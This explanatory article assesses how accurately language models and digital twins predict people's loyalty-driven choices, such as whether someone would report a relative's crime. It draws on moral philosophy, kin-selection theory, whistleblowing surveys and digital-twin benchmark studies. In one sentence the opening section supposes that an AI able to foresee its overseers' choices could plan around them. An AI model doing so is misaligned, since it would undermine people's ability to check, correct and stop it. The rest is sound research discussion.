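# How reliably AI systems predict individual decisions driven by loyalty and attachment

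## What does it mean to predict a decision made out of loyalty?

A loyalty-driven decision is a choice someone makes for the sake of a particular person or group because of a bond with them. For example, a woman refuses to testify against her brother, or a soldier stays behind with a wounded friend. Such choices often require the person to give something up, and sometimes they leave the world worse off overall than another choice would have. Social scientists now use language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) to forecast how people will answer surveys and behave in experiments. The accuracy of those forecasts when attachment drives the choice matters for research and for human oversight, meaning people's ability to check, correct and stop an AI system. A system that could foresee its overseers' choices might be able to plan around them.

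### Loyalty and the total good

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) gave the standard example of a decision made out of loyalty. A man can rescue only one of two people from a catastrophe, his wife or a stranger, and he saves his wife. A moral theorist might defend him with the general principle that a man may save his wife in situations of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) recounts Williams's reply that a man who reasons this way has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his only thought was that she was his wife.

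Williams cared less about which answer a theory gives than about the considerations used to reach it. Those considerations matter to a forecaster too, because they affect predictions about other cases. A forecaster who believes the man gave his wife's life and a stranger's equal weight, then broke the tie in her favour, will correctly predict that he rescues her. But that forecaster will also expect him to abandon her to save two strangers, and may well be wrong.

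Williams's main target was utilitarianism, the classic form of consequentialism, which holds that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. According to utilitarianism, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, and a benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives an example of how consequentialism conflicts with ordinary morality. Suppose I can give *x* units of good to my friend or *x* + 1 units to a stranger. The consequentialist must say I should help the stranger, unless doing so causes some further harm, such as damage to the friendship.

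Most people believe in special obligations, which are duties a person owes to particular people, such as a child or a friend, and not to everyone equally. These duties depend on relationships. If Peter is Mary's friend and Paul is not, Peter has a reason to buy Mary dinner that Paul lacks, even when Paul could do it just as easily. Philosophers disagree about how strong such reasons are. Lange (2022) distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Where morality only permits it, two decent people can choose differently, and a forecaster cannot predict either person's choice from moral knowledge alone.

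Some consequentialists defend favouring friends and family. Henry Sidgwick argued that people do the most good by looking after those near them, because natural affection moves them to act and neglect hurts more when it comes from someone close. Peter Railton argued that a good consequentialist would cultivate a disposition to favour loved ones, even though it will sometimes produce a slightly worse result. Critics object that Railton must still count acts of friendship that produce worse results as wrong. So favouring a friend does not by itself show that someone has rejected consequentialism. The informative cases are those in which favouring the friend would do less good overall.

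Loyal people can still be predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* defines loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, at possible cost, and a forecaster can use such a disposition to predict what someone will do. A recent account by the philosopher Purdy goes further and treats loyalty as "judgement insensitive", meaning that the loyal person acts because she sees that an act serves her friend, whatever else she thinks of it. The encyclopedia entry suggests that this may be true only of blind loyalty. Where it is true, a forecaster needs to know only whom she is loyal to, and not how she weighs the act's costs and benefits.

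Several philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a kind of consequentialism by changing how it ranks outcomes. For example, suppose a husband counts each stranger's life as 1 and his wife's as *w*. He saves her from a fire rather than *n* strangers whenever *w* is greater than *n*, and anyone who knows *w* can predict every choice of this type. But *w* is hard to find because it varies from person to person and from one relationship to the next. Loyalties can also conflict, and a friend can forfeit loyalty by a serious enough failure. The eighteenth-century consequentialist William Godwin asked "what magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", but a forecaster who ignores personal attachment will miss what decides the case, whether or not that attachment matters morally.

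### How a language model makes a prediction

A base model is a language model that has had only its first training on text, from which it learns to continue text as people actually write it, errors included. Developers then put it through post-training, which rewards correct or helpful replies and makes the model follow instructions, reason and give approved answers. The familiar chatbots have all gone through post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that it consistently worsened models' fit to human choices. A related fault is hyper-rationality, in which models tend to predict that people will choose more by self-interested calculation than they really do.

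Researchers can ask a chatbot a question directly. With a base model, they usually write out the experiment as a transcript, stop where the participant responds, and read the probability the model gives to each possible response. In either case, the forecast depends on the information the model has about the people involved.

The simplest method is to ask the AI system about people in general, such as whether people report a brother's crime. Another method adds a demographic profile, such as age, gender, race and politics, and asks how a person with that profile would answer. Its weakness is that two people with the same profile get the same forecast, even if they feel very differently about their brothers.

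A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed information about a real person and then answers as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset covering over 2,000 people. These answers ran to about 128,000 characters and covered personality, economic preferences and many other topics. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, instead used interviews in which an AI talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They had to withhold the answers they meant to predict, and remove questions that overlapped with them, because otherwise the model could have found the answers in its input.

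Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on other people's choices, whereas the methods above change only the text the model receives. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies fine-tuning to fourteen base models, using participants' choices in psychology experiments. The newest large example is Chiron, the model in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained and tested it on 288,307 person records, some of them synthetic, containing about 1.4 million decisions.

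Comparisons between fine-tuned models and digital twins need care. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that included other participants' answers to the test questions, so the model could learn how most people reply. Ye and colleagues also tested Chiron on subject areas they had kept out of its prediction training. That test is harder, and closer to forecasting a loyal act that no survey has covered.

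### What the prediction is about

In an invented example, a researcher asks 100 people whether they would report a brother's crime, and 70 say no. When the researcher asks about a stranger who committed the same crime, only 20 say no.

A forecaster can try to predict three things about a decision made out of loyalty. The first is what most people do. Here, 70% would not report a brother. The second is how the choice changes with relational closeness, researchers' term for how close the chooser is to the person affected, from stranger to family member. In this case, moving from stranger to brother raises refusals to report by 50 percentage points. A model that forecast 90% for the brother and 40% for the stranger would get that change exactly right but both levels wrong. The third is what one named person does, such as whether Anna, who took part, would report a brother.

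Predicting one target well does not mean predicting the others well. With no other information, the best guess about each participant is "no". That guess is right for 70 of them, but making it for everyone implies that nobody would report a brother. Park and colleagues similarly warn that their own simulations could predict individuals well and still understate how much people differ.

The wording of the question put to the model matters just as much. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test in which someone witnesses a crime, of varying severity, committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The model then answers one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" The first calls for a moral judgement, the second for a prediction of what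 people do, and the third for what the model itself would do. Models' answers to the three questions differ, so asking a model whether it would report its own brother does not test how well it predicts people's decisions.

The human data also need scrutiny, because the 100 people in the example only stated an intention. Some of the 70 might talk when the police call, and some of the 30 might keep quiet. A model that reproduces their answers has therefore predicted survey responses rather than behaviour. Other studies record moral judgements, and fewer record real behaviour, as Park and colleagues did with economic games played for money.

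### What the scores mean

In its simplest form, accuracy is the share of answers that a forecaster gets right. A forecaster who always answers "no" about the brother is 70% accurate without knowing anything about the individuals. This 70% is the modal baseline, the accuracy a forecaster reaches by giving everyone the sample's most common answer. We can't tell much from an accuracy score without comparing it to this baseline.

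Correlation across people measures whether the predictions rank individuals correctly on a single question. It runs from 1 for a perfect match through 0 for no relation to −1 for a perfect reversal. Three forecasters of the brother question show what it adds:

| Forecaster | Correct out of 100 | Forecast share of "no" | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "no" for everyone | 70 | 100% | None (the forecasts never vary) |
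| Picks 30 people by lot to say "yes" | 58 on average | 70% | 0 on average |
| Picks 30 people to say "yes" and is right about 15 | 70 | 70% | 0.29 |

The forecaster who draws lots matches the population perfectly but predicts individuals less accurately than the one who always says "no". The forecaster who finds 15 of the 30 reporters is no more accurate than the one who always says "no", but can partly tell reporters from non-reporters. The correlation in that row is the product of the two counts of correct answers minus the product of the two counts of errors, divided by the product of the group sizes: (15 × 55 − 15 × 15) / (30 × 70) = 0.29.

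Some papers instead report a correlation across questions, which compares one person's whole set of answers with the model's. This correlation can be high even if the model can't tell any two people apart. Nearly everyone would report a murder and hardly anyone would report a parking offence, so a model that has learned only this will track each person's pattern of answers. Zhang and Ma (2026) reported both measures in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and found that the correlation across questions was consistently higher.

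"Accuracy" also changes meaning when people answer on a scale. Peng and colleagues divide the average distance between forecast and answer by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure is lenient, since a forecaster who always chose the midpoint, 4, could never score below 0.5, and in their data random answers scored 0.63.

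When a model gives probabilities, researchers can also score its confidence. Binz and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual response, so a lower score is better. In the brother example, a model that gives "no" a 70% chance for every participant averages 0.61. A model that gives "no" a 99% chance averages 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a 50% chance, even though both models always rate "no" as more likely.

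People are not perfectly consistent either. Suppose the researcher returns two weeks later and 80 of the 100 give the same answer as before. This 80% is the test-retest agreement. Always predicting "no" is right 70% of the time, so knowledge of individuals can add roughly ten points, and a twin with 75% accuracy has gained half of them. Some studies instead divide the model's accuracy by the retest figure, which gives this twin 94% but also gives 88% to the forecaster who always says "no". In Park and colleagues' main survey, the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time and participants agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time.

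Test-retest agreement is a benchmark for forecasts, but a forecast can exceed it. Someone who would say "no" on nine days out of ten repeats her own answer only 82% of the time, while a forecaster who always predicts "no" for her is right 90% of the time. The benchmark is mainly useful for interpreting failure. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) notes that the correlation between people and their twins depends on both the quality of the model and how predictable the outcome is. A poor score on the brother question might come from a poor model or from people whose own answers are unstable, and asking them again helps to tell which. The gravest choices made out of loyalty can't be retested this way. Williams's husband chooses once, so any retest has to rely on hypothetical versions of his choice or on decisions with much less at stake.

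## How do people choose when someone close to them is at stake?

People do more for relatives and friends than for strangers, and are less willing to report them for wrongdoing. To predict these choices, an AI system would need to know how sharply behaviour changes with the closeness of the relationship and how much people differ from one another. Researchers have measured both, mostly by asking people what they would do.

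### Hamilton's rule

In 1963 and 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. It does so when

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the relative, both in units of fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring). The term *r* is genetic relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. If an act brings a benefit of 50 units, a person who followed the rule would do it for a sibling at any cost below 25 units (0.5 × 50), and for a cousin at any cost below 6.25. At a cost of 10, they would help the sibling but not the cousin.

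The same calculation applies to lives. If *B* is one life, the rule favours accepting up to a 50% risk of death to save a sibling and up to 12.5% to save a cousin. It favours accepting certain death only if that saves at least three siblings or nine cousins.

A forecaster could use such a rule without knowing anything about people's feelings, since relatedness is usually recorded. But *The inclusive fitness controversy* describes Hamilton's rule as the condition under which a trait becomes more common in a population, so the rule is about evolution rather than decisions. People may have inherited tendencies that fit the rule on average and still break it in a particular case. Favouring relatives is also weak evidence for the rule, because the rule depends on how much the recipient needs the help as well as on relatedness, as *Family ties* points out.

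The rule also doesn't easily account for Williams's husband, who normally shares no more genes with his wife than with the stranger. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* extends the theory to spouses and in-laws, on the grounds that they can share a genetic interest in the next generation. This helps explain the husband's choice if the couple have children, but not why someone would take a risk for a friend. Biologists more often explain that by the prospect of having the favour returned.

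### Paying to help a relative

In *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, Levy and Lo (2022) tested the rule with real money. They asked people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem for the most they would pay for a particular person to receive a gift. The gift was $50 at MIT and 100 shekels (about $28) in Jerusalem. The recipient could be a sibling, half-sibling, cousin, twin or randomly chosen student.

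The computer then drew a random price. If the price was below the amount the participant had named, she paid the price and the researchers posted the gift to the recipient. Otherwise she paid nothing and no gift was sent. Participants therefore did best by naming the most they were willing to pay. Someone who would pay up to $20 for her cousin but names $30 may end up paying $25. If she names $10, she may miss the chance to help for $15.

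Average payments rose with relatedness, much as the rule predicts. The rule accounted for 94% of the variation in the averages (R² = 0.94). The clear exception was identical twins, for whom people offered much less than the full value of the gift.

The agreement is looser than that figure suggests. In Levy and Lo's regression on individual answers, moving from no relatedness to complete relatedness raised the offer by 65% of the gift's value, where the rule predicts 100%. They analysed only the 151 of 256 participants who passed two checks of understanding and rationality, which may have removed people who decide less methodically. Feelings also mattered, since among recipients of the same type, such as two brothers, people offered their favourite about 8% of the gift's value more than their least favourite. The experiment included no friends or spouses, so we can't tell whether people would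 have paid as much for someone they loved but weren't related to.

Levy and Lo also asked participants a hypothetical question about the highest risk of death they would accept to save a recipient who would otherwise certainly die. The average answers again rose with relatedness, with an R² of 0.87, but most were higher than the rule predicts. The fitted line implies that people would accept a 34% chance of death for someone unrelated to them and 75% for a sibling, compared with 0% and 50% under the rule. Levy and Lo attribute the excess to "cheap talk", because the answers had no real consequences. That is plausible, although the two questions differ in what is at stake as well as in whether the choice is real.

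The result for physical effort is similar but weaker. In a 2007 experiment by Madsen and colleagues, people held an uncomfortable position for longer when the money they earned went to closer relatives. Levy and Lo describe the relation as not very strong.

Closeness doesn't always make people more protective. McManus, Kleiman Weiner and Young (2020) cite a finding that people are more willing to sacrifice one brother to save five brothers than to sacrifice one stranger to save five strangers. A forecaster who had learned only that people avoid harming their brothers would predict the opposite, missing that closeness raises the value of the five as well as the one.

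### Reporting someone close

Reporting a wrongdoer sets loyalty against fairness. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked American online workers to imagine witnessing seven offences, ranging from the theft of $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. For each offence, participants rated how likely they would be to report the culprit, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member. Three surveys gave the following average ratings, with standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ) in brackets:

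| Culprit | First survey (83 people) | Second survey (142 people) | Third survey (151 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.32 (1.10) | 5.42 (1.01) | 5.23 (1.05) |
| Acquaintance | 5.02 (1.11) | 5.16 (1.09) | 4.89 (1.07) |
| Close friend | 4.48 (1.25) | 4.31 (1.39) | 4.09 (1.30) |
| Family member | 4.27 (1.35) | 4.00 (1.54) | 3.74 (1.46) |

Willingness to report fell with each step in closeness. The biggest drop was between an acquaintance and a close friend, neither of whom is a relative. In the second survey, willingness fell by 0.85 points between those two, but by only 0.31 points between a friend and a family member. So genetic relatedness can't explain most of this pattern, and attachment is a better candidate.

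In the second survey, the offence affected willingness to report more than the relationship did. Average willingness ranged from about 3.2 for using and selling marijuana to 6.4 for the stabbing, while the gap between stranger and family member was 1.42. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review, found that more serious wrongdoing was associated with stronger intentions to report in all 14 studies that tested this. *Crime severity, relational distance, and bystander reporting* (West, Huff and Saldana, 2023) found that people were more willing to report severe crimes and less willing to report people close to them. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found that language models predicted the same two trends when asked what people do.

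The evidence suggests that people favour those close to them more strongly as offences become more serious. *When push comes shove loyalty trumps justice*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes research by Weidman and colleagues in which people said they would protect those close to them. The gap between how they treated close others and strangers widened as the offence grew worse. Children's actual behaviour shows a similar pattern. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, children told on members of their own group and of another group at equally high rates after a mild transgression. After a severe one, they were significantly less likely to tell on their own group. A forecaster therefore can't assume that closeness has the same effect for serious offences as for petty ones.

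"Closeness" can also mean different things. An earlier review of workplace studies had unexpectedly found that people were more willing to report wrongdoers who were closer to them. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants and separated emotional closeness from closeness in rank. Feeling attached to the wrongdoer lowered intentions to report by 0.46 standard deviations. Being near the wrongdoer in the organisation's hierarchy raised them by 0.34, probably because reporting a superior is riskier. Colleagues of equal rank are also more likely to be friends, so the two effects can cancel out.

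Some studies have found that closeness to the culprit has no significant effect. De La Fuente Vilar, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Culture of Silence*, asked 163 people from the UK and China to write a witness report about a road accident. Some had to imagine that the driver was someone they had earlier named as close to them. This made no significant difference to how much they disclosed, although the sample was smaller than the 206 people the researchers had calculated they needed. In *When traits meet contexts*, a study of cyberbullying among young Chinese adults, bystanders were more supportive when the victim was a friend, but their relationship with the bully had no significant effect. Closeness to the person harmed may matter as much as closeness to the person responsible, and in most whistleblowing surveys the victim is a stranger.

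### What people think they owe

Ranking relationships from distant to close leaves out what each one is for. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked 423 Americans how much each of 20 relationships should involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating, on a scale from −100 to 100. Housemates averaged 87 for reciprocity but only 25 for care, while romantic partners averaged 85 for reciprocity and 92 for care. The boss-employee relationship scored highest on hierarchy.

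Another 1,320 Americans then judged how wrong various acts would be in ten of these relationships. The first group's expectations predicted these judgements better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. For example, a mother who fails to feed her hungry child is blamed far more than a restaurant owner who fails to feed a hungry customer who can't pay. Predicting such a judgement requires knowing whether that kind of relationship obliges one person to provide for the other, not just whether the two are close.

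*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* notes that people give moral credit for helping a stranger but little for helping a close relative, yet may judge it gravely wrong not to help family. A loyal act may therefore feel like the minimum someone owes. However, these studies measured moral judgements, and a person can think an act is wrong and do it anyway.

### Fires and disasters

In *Affiliative behaviour during escape to building exits*, Sime (1983) studied the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, in which 50 people died. He found that people's ties to others in the building affected how they escaped, and that family members tried to get out as a group. If they had thought only of their own safety, each would have headed for the nearest exit.

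Mawson (2005) reviewed research on a wide range of threats in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*. He concluded that the typical response to danger is to seek out familiar people and places, even if this means staying near the danger or moving towards it. In his account, people find being separated from those they are attached to more distressing than physical danger. This suggests that parents who don't know where their child is will look for the child before they leave.

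This evidence has weaknesses that a laboratory experiment doesn't. Much of it comes from survivors, who may misremember their reasons, and people who died while searching can't be interviewed. Families who leave together may simply have been together when the alarm went off. The studies also describe what people commonly do, which offers little help in predicting who will turn back. Deliberate self-sacrifice, including for a group with which someone feels a deep oneness (identity fusion), is rarer still.

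### Stated and real choices

Most of the numbers above come from people describing what they would do. Two well-known experiments compared such answers with real choices and found gaps in different directions.

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave people money that they could keep only by letting another person receive painful electric shocks. People kept more of the money when the choice was real than when they only imagined it. When the researchers added more detail to the imagined version, answers moved closer to real behaviour, so part of the gap came from the lack of detail.

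Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice in a cage were about to receive a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

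In the first experiment people acted more selfishly than they had said they would, and in the second they were more willing than they had said to harm one person to spare five. A forecaster therefore can't correct survey answers by shifting them all in the same direction. Neither experiment involved anyone the participants loved, so they don't show which direction the error runs for decisions driven by loyalty. A woman's survey answer about whether she would report her brother's crime could be wrong in either direction, because she doesn't have to face him after reporting him or lie to the police to protect him.

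There is little evidence on how often people report real wrongdoing. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites a figure of 39% for the share of Australian public employees who disclosed wrongdoing they had witnessed. A 2018 business survey cited by Batolas and colleagues puts the share at about 70%. These rates depend heavily on the workplace and on what counts as wrongdoing, and they don't separate reports about friends from reports about strangers.

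Waytz and colleagues came closer to real decisions in two further studies. They asked 135 people to recall a time when they had reported someone they knew or chosen not to. Those who recalled reporting said fairness had driven them more than loyalty (7.98 against 4.72 on a ten-point scale), while those who recalled staying silent said loyalty had driven them more (7.55 against 4.51). The researchers told each participant which kind of occasion to recall, so the study can't show how often people report. Participants may also have remembered their motives as clearer than they were.

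In the other study, 157 online workers saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and could recommend blocking that person from future jobs. Workers who had just written an essay on fairness averaged 4.36 on a seven-point measure of reporting, against 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty. The workers believed their report could keep the person from getting work, but that person was a stranger. None of these studies measured real decisions about whether to report a relative.

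### How much the relationship explains

Relatedness predicts people's average choices much better than their individual ones. In Levy and Lo's study, it accounted for 94% of the variation in average payments but only 31% in individual answers. For the hypothetical risk of death, it accounted for 87% of the variation in averages and 25% in individual answers. Adding age, sex, years of living together and favouritism raised the individual figures only to 35% for payments and 26% for risk of death.

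For reporting wrongdoing, the share is smaller. The means and standard deviations that Waytz and colleagues published for their second survey allow a rough breakdown of the variation in people's ratings, averaged over the seven offences:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| How willing the person is to report anyone | 63% |
| Whether the culprit is a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative | 17% |
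| Everything else, including how sharply each person separates family from strangers | 20% |

In the workplace experiments, attachment accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's willingness to report a colleague. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person asked about a distant colleague would be more willing to report than a random person asked about a close one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% if attachment had no effect.

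People also differ most when someone close to them is involved. In the second survey, the standard deviation rose from 1.01 for strangers to 1.54 for family members. The average rating for family members was 4.00, which puts about two-thirds of people between 2.5 and 5.5, so some would probably report a relative and others probably wouldn't. Part of the increase may come from the scale, since ratings for strangers were near the top and had less room to vary.

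Answers about family were also the easiest to change. Before the second survey, half the participants wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, and half wrote on why loyalty matters more. The fairness group was 0.88 points more willing than the loyalty group to report a family member, but only 0.11 points more willing to report a stranger. In the third survey, which presented the essays as a separate study, the gap for family was smaller, at 0.59 points. If a few minutes of writing can change answers this much, some of the variation between people probably reflects what was on their minds that day.

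A person's stated values help only a little in predicting whether they would report someone. In the first survey, how much people valued fairness over loyalty had a correlation of 0.28 with their overall willingness to report, accounting for about 8% of the variation. A forecaster who knows only that the culprit is Anna's brother can expect her to be less willing to report him than to report a stranger, but doesn't know how willing she is to report people in general. Her answers about other people and other offences would be a better guide to that than the relationship is.

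## How well can an AI system predict one particular person's choices?

A digital twin uses information that a relationship label leaves out, such as a person's answers to hundreds of other questions. Two large studies measured how much this helps. Park and colleagues found that twins predict people's survey answers fairly well, but predict their choices with money no better than guessing the average. Peng and colleagues tested twins on 164 new outcomes and found that the twins' answers only weakly reflected the differences between people. Neither study made anyone choose between a loved one and something else, so they provide only indirect evidence about loyalty.

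### Survey answers

Park and colleagues tested their twins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. For each of the 1,052 participants, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model one of several kinds of information and told it to answer as that person. The participants took the survey again two weeks later.

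Knowledge of individuals could raise accuracy by 20.2 percentage points, from the modal baseline of 59.3% to the test-retest agreement of 79.5%. Twins with both interviews and survey answers reached 72.8%, a gain of 13.5 points, or 67% of the possible gain. The table gives the same calculation for the other forecasts.

| Basis of the forecast | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest agreement | Share of headroom gained |
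|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

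A demographic profile was little help in predicting individuals. The freely available model Qwen3.5-27B reached only 62.2% from demographics, even after fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% when it also had interviews and surveys, so the interviews and surveys account for most of the gain.

This result was possible without a language model. Decision trees, a much older statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographics and each person's other survey answers. But unlike the Claude twins, the trees had to learn from other people's answers to the question being predicted. A twin is more useful when nobody has answered the question yet, which is likely for an unusual choice about a particular brother.

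Park and colleagues found that participants had already given the answer to about one survey question in ten during the interview. For about four in ten, the interview gave a basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers removed a random 80% of the interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so much of the interview was redundant.

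### The "85%" figure

The 2024 first version of Park and colleagues' study became known for the claim that its twins were 85% accurate. Peng and colleagues explain that this figure was the twins' accuracy divided by participants' test-retest agreement. With retest agreement near 80%, a twin that scores 85% gets almost a third of its answers wrong.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports early results of 0.83 for interviews alone, 0.86 for interviews and surveys together, and 0.74 for demographics alone, so most of the headline figure could be reached without knowing much about anyone. In the revised version of November 2026, a forecaster who predicts the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the same measure. The twins' 92% is a real improvement on that, but it does not mean they have nearly perfect knowledge of a person.

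### Choices with money at stake

The participants also played four games for a bonus of up to $10. One was the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. The others were a trust game, which each participant played in both roles, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. These games are the study's best evidence about real decisions that cost the chooser money.

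Park and colleagues scored each choice from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between forecast and choice. Random guesses were off by 0.39, and guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. AI twins given interviews and surveys were off by 0.29, and twins given only demographics by 0.27, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21, which left room for better forecasts, but adding interviews and surveys did not improve them.

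The fine-tuned model did better, with an error of 0.24, but it made the same prediction for nearly everyone. A single prediction can beat the mean on this measure because the average distance from people's actual choices is smallest at the median. Suppose four people give away half their money and a fifth gives nothing. Guessing the mean, 0.4, for all five is off by 0.16 on average, while guessing the median, 0.5, is off by 0.10. A model can therefore achieve a lower error in these games without using any information about individuals.

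Human inconsistency explains only part of the error. The retest figure of 0.21 compares two choices by the same person, both of which vary, whereas a forecast is compared with only one. If each person's choices vary around their usual choice in a bell curve, a forecaster who knew everyone's usual choice would be off by about 0.15 (0.21 divided by the square root of 2), or about half the twins' error. This estimate is rough because some of the games allow only a few choices, but it suggests that a better forecaster could be much more accurate than the twins.

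The correlations support this. Participants' choices two weeks later had a correlation of 0.90 with their first choices, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for twins with interview or survey data. If participants' inconsistency were the main problem, their second choices would have matched their first about as poorly as the twins' did. Twins with only demographics or a short self-description did better, at 0.56 and 0.57. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team calculates correlations across questions for each participant, so the 0.90 means that people who gave more in one game than in another usually did so again.

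The twins predicted personality less well than attitudes but better than decisions about money. Park and colleagues measured five traits, such as extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5. Guessing the average for everyone was off by 0.65, the best twins by 0.47 and the retest by 0.30, so the twins closed about half the gap between guessing the average and the retest. Overall, the twins were good at predicting what people say about themselves and the world, but bad at predicting what they do with money. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to hyper-rationality. They also suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how people act on them when something is at stake. The same problem could affect predictions about loyalty, since many people who say that family comes first have never had to give anything up for it.

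### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues ran the broadest test of digital twins so far, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. They invited participants from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, ranging from willingness to share a news article to the likelihood of applying for a job. Most were attitudes, judgements and stated intentions rather than real behaviour.

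*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes this dataset as pairing 500 input questions with 88 held-out questions across 17 tasks. In earlier results, the original twins averaged 71.7% accuracy on the held-out questions, about 88% of the retest figure, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*. But Peng and colleagues point out that nobody had compared those twins with a model given only demographics.

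They made that comparison in the new studies, using GPT-4.1 from the company OpenAI:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the twins the full set of answers made them no more accurate than giving them demographics, to within statistical error. It did help them rank people slightly better. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

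On a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that predicts 3 and 5 has the same error as one that predicts 3 for both, but only the first ranks them correctly.

The twins' answers were also too close to the model's defaults. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.175 from the answers the same model gave with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the real person's answers. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal publisher's news release, describes the twins as closer to generic personas than to the real people.

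*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with personality questionnaires. A model could often have a low average error even if its predictions for each person stayed close to what it would predict for people in general. The clearest evidence of individual prediction came from GPT-4, but only for some traits.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' results differ partly because they scored predictions differently. Park and colleagues counted a survey prediction as right only if it matched the person's answer exactly, so random guessing scored 35%. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, which raised the score for random guessing to 63% and left less room for personal information to improve it.

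The correlations aren't directly comparable either, because Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people, which tends to give lower figures than calculating across questions. But this doesn't fully explain the gap. For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues also report correlations from a method that normally compares people on one question at a time. These were 0.64 for their best twins, still far above 0.20, and 0.76 on retest.

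The choice of model may explain some of the rest. Park and colleagues' normalised score for interviews and surveys rose from 0.86 in the first version of their paper, which used GPT-4o, to 0.92 in the revised version, which used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 on a different setting. Their data are public, so researchers could run Opus 5.5 on the same 164 outcomes to see how much the model matters.

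The most likely explanation is how closely the personal information matched the questions. A two-hour interview about someone's life, family and politics is closely related to the topics in the General Social Survey, while a personality test is less relevant to whether that person would share a particular article. Park and colleagues' results support this, because the same model with the same interviews did well on survey questions but failed on the games.

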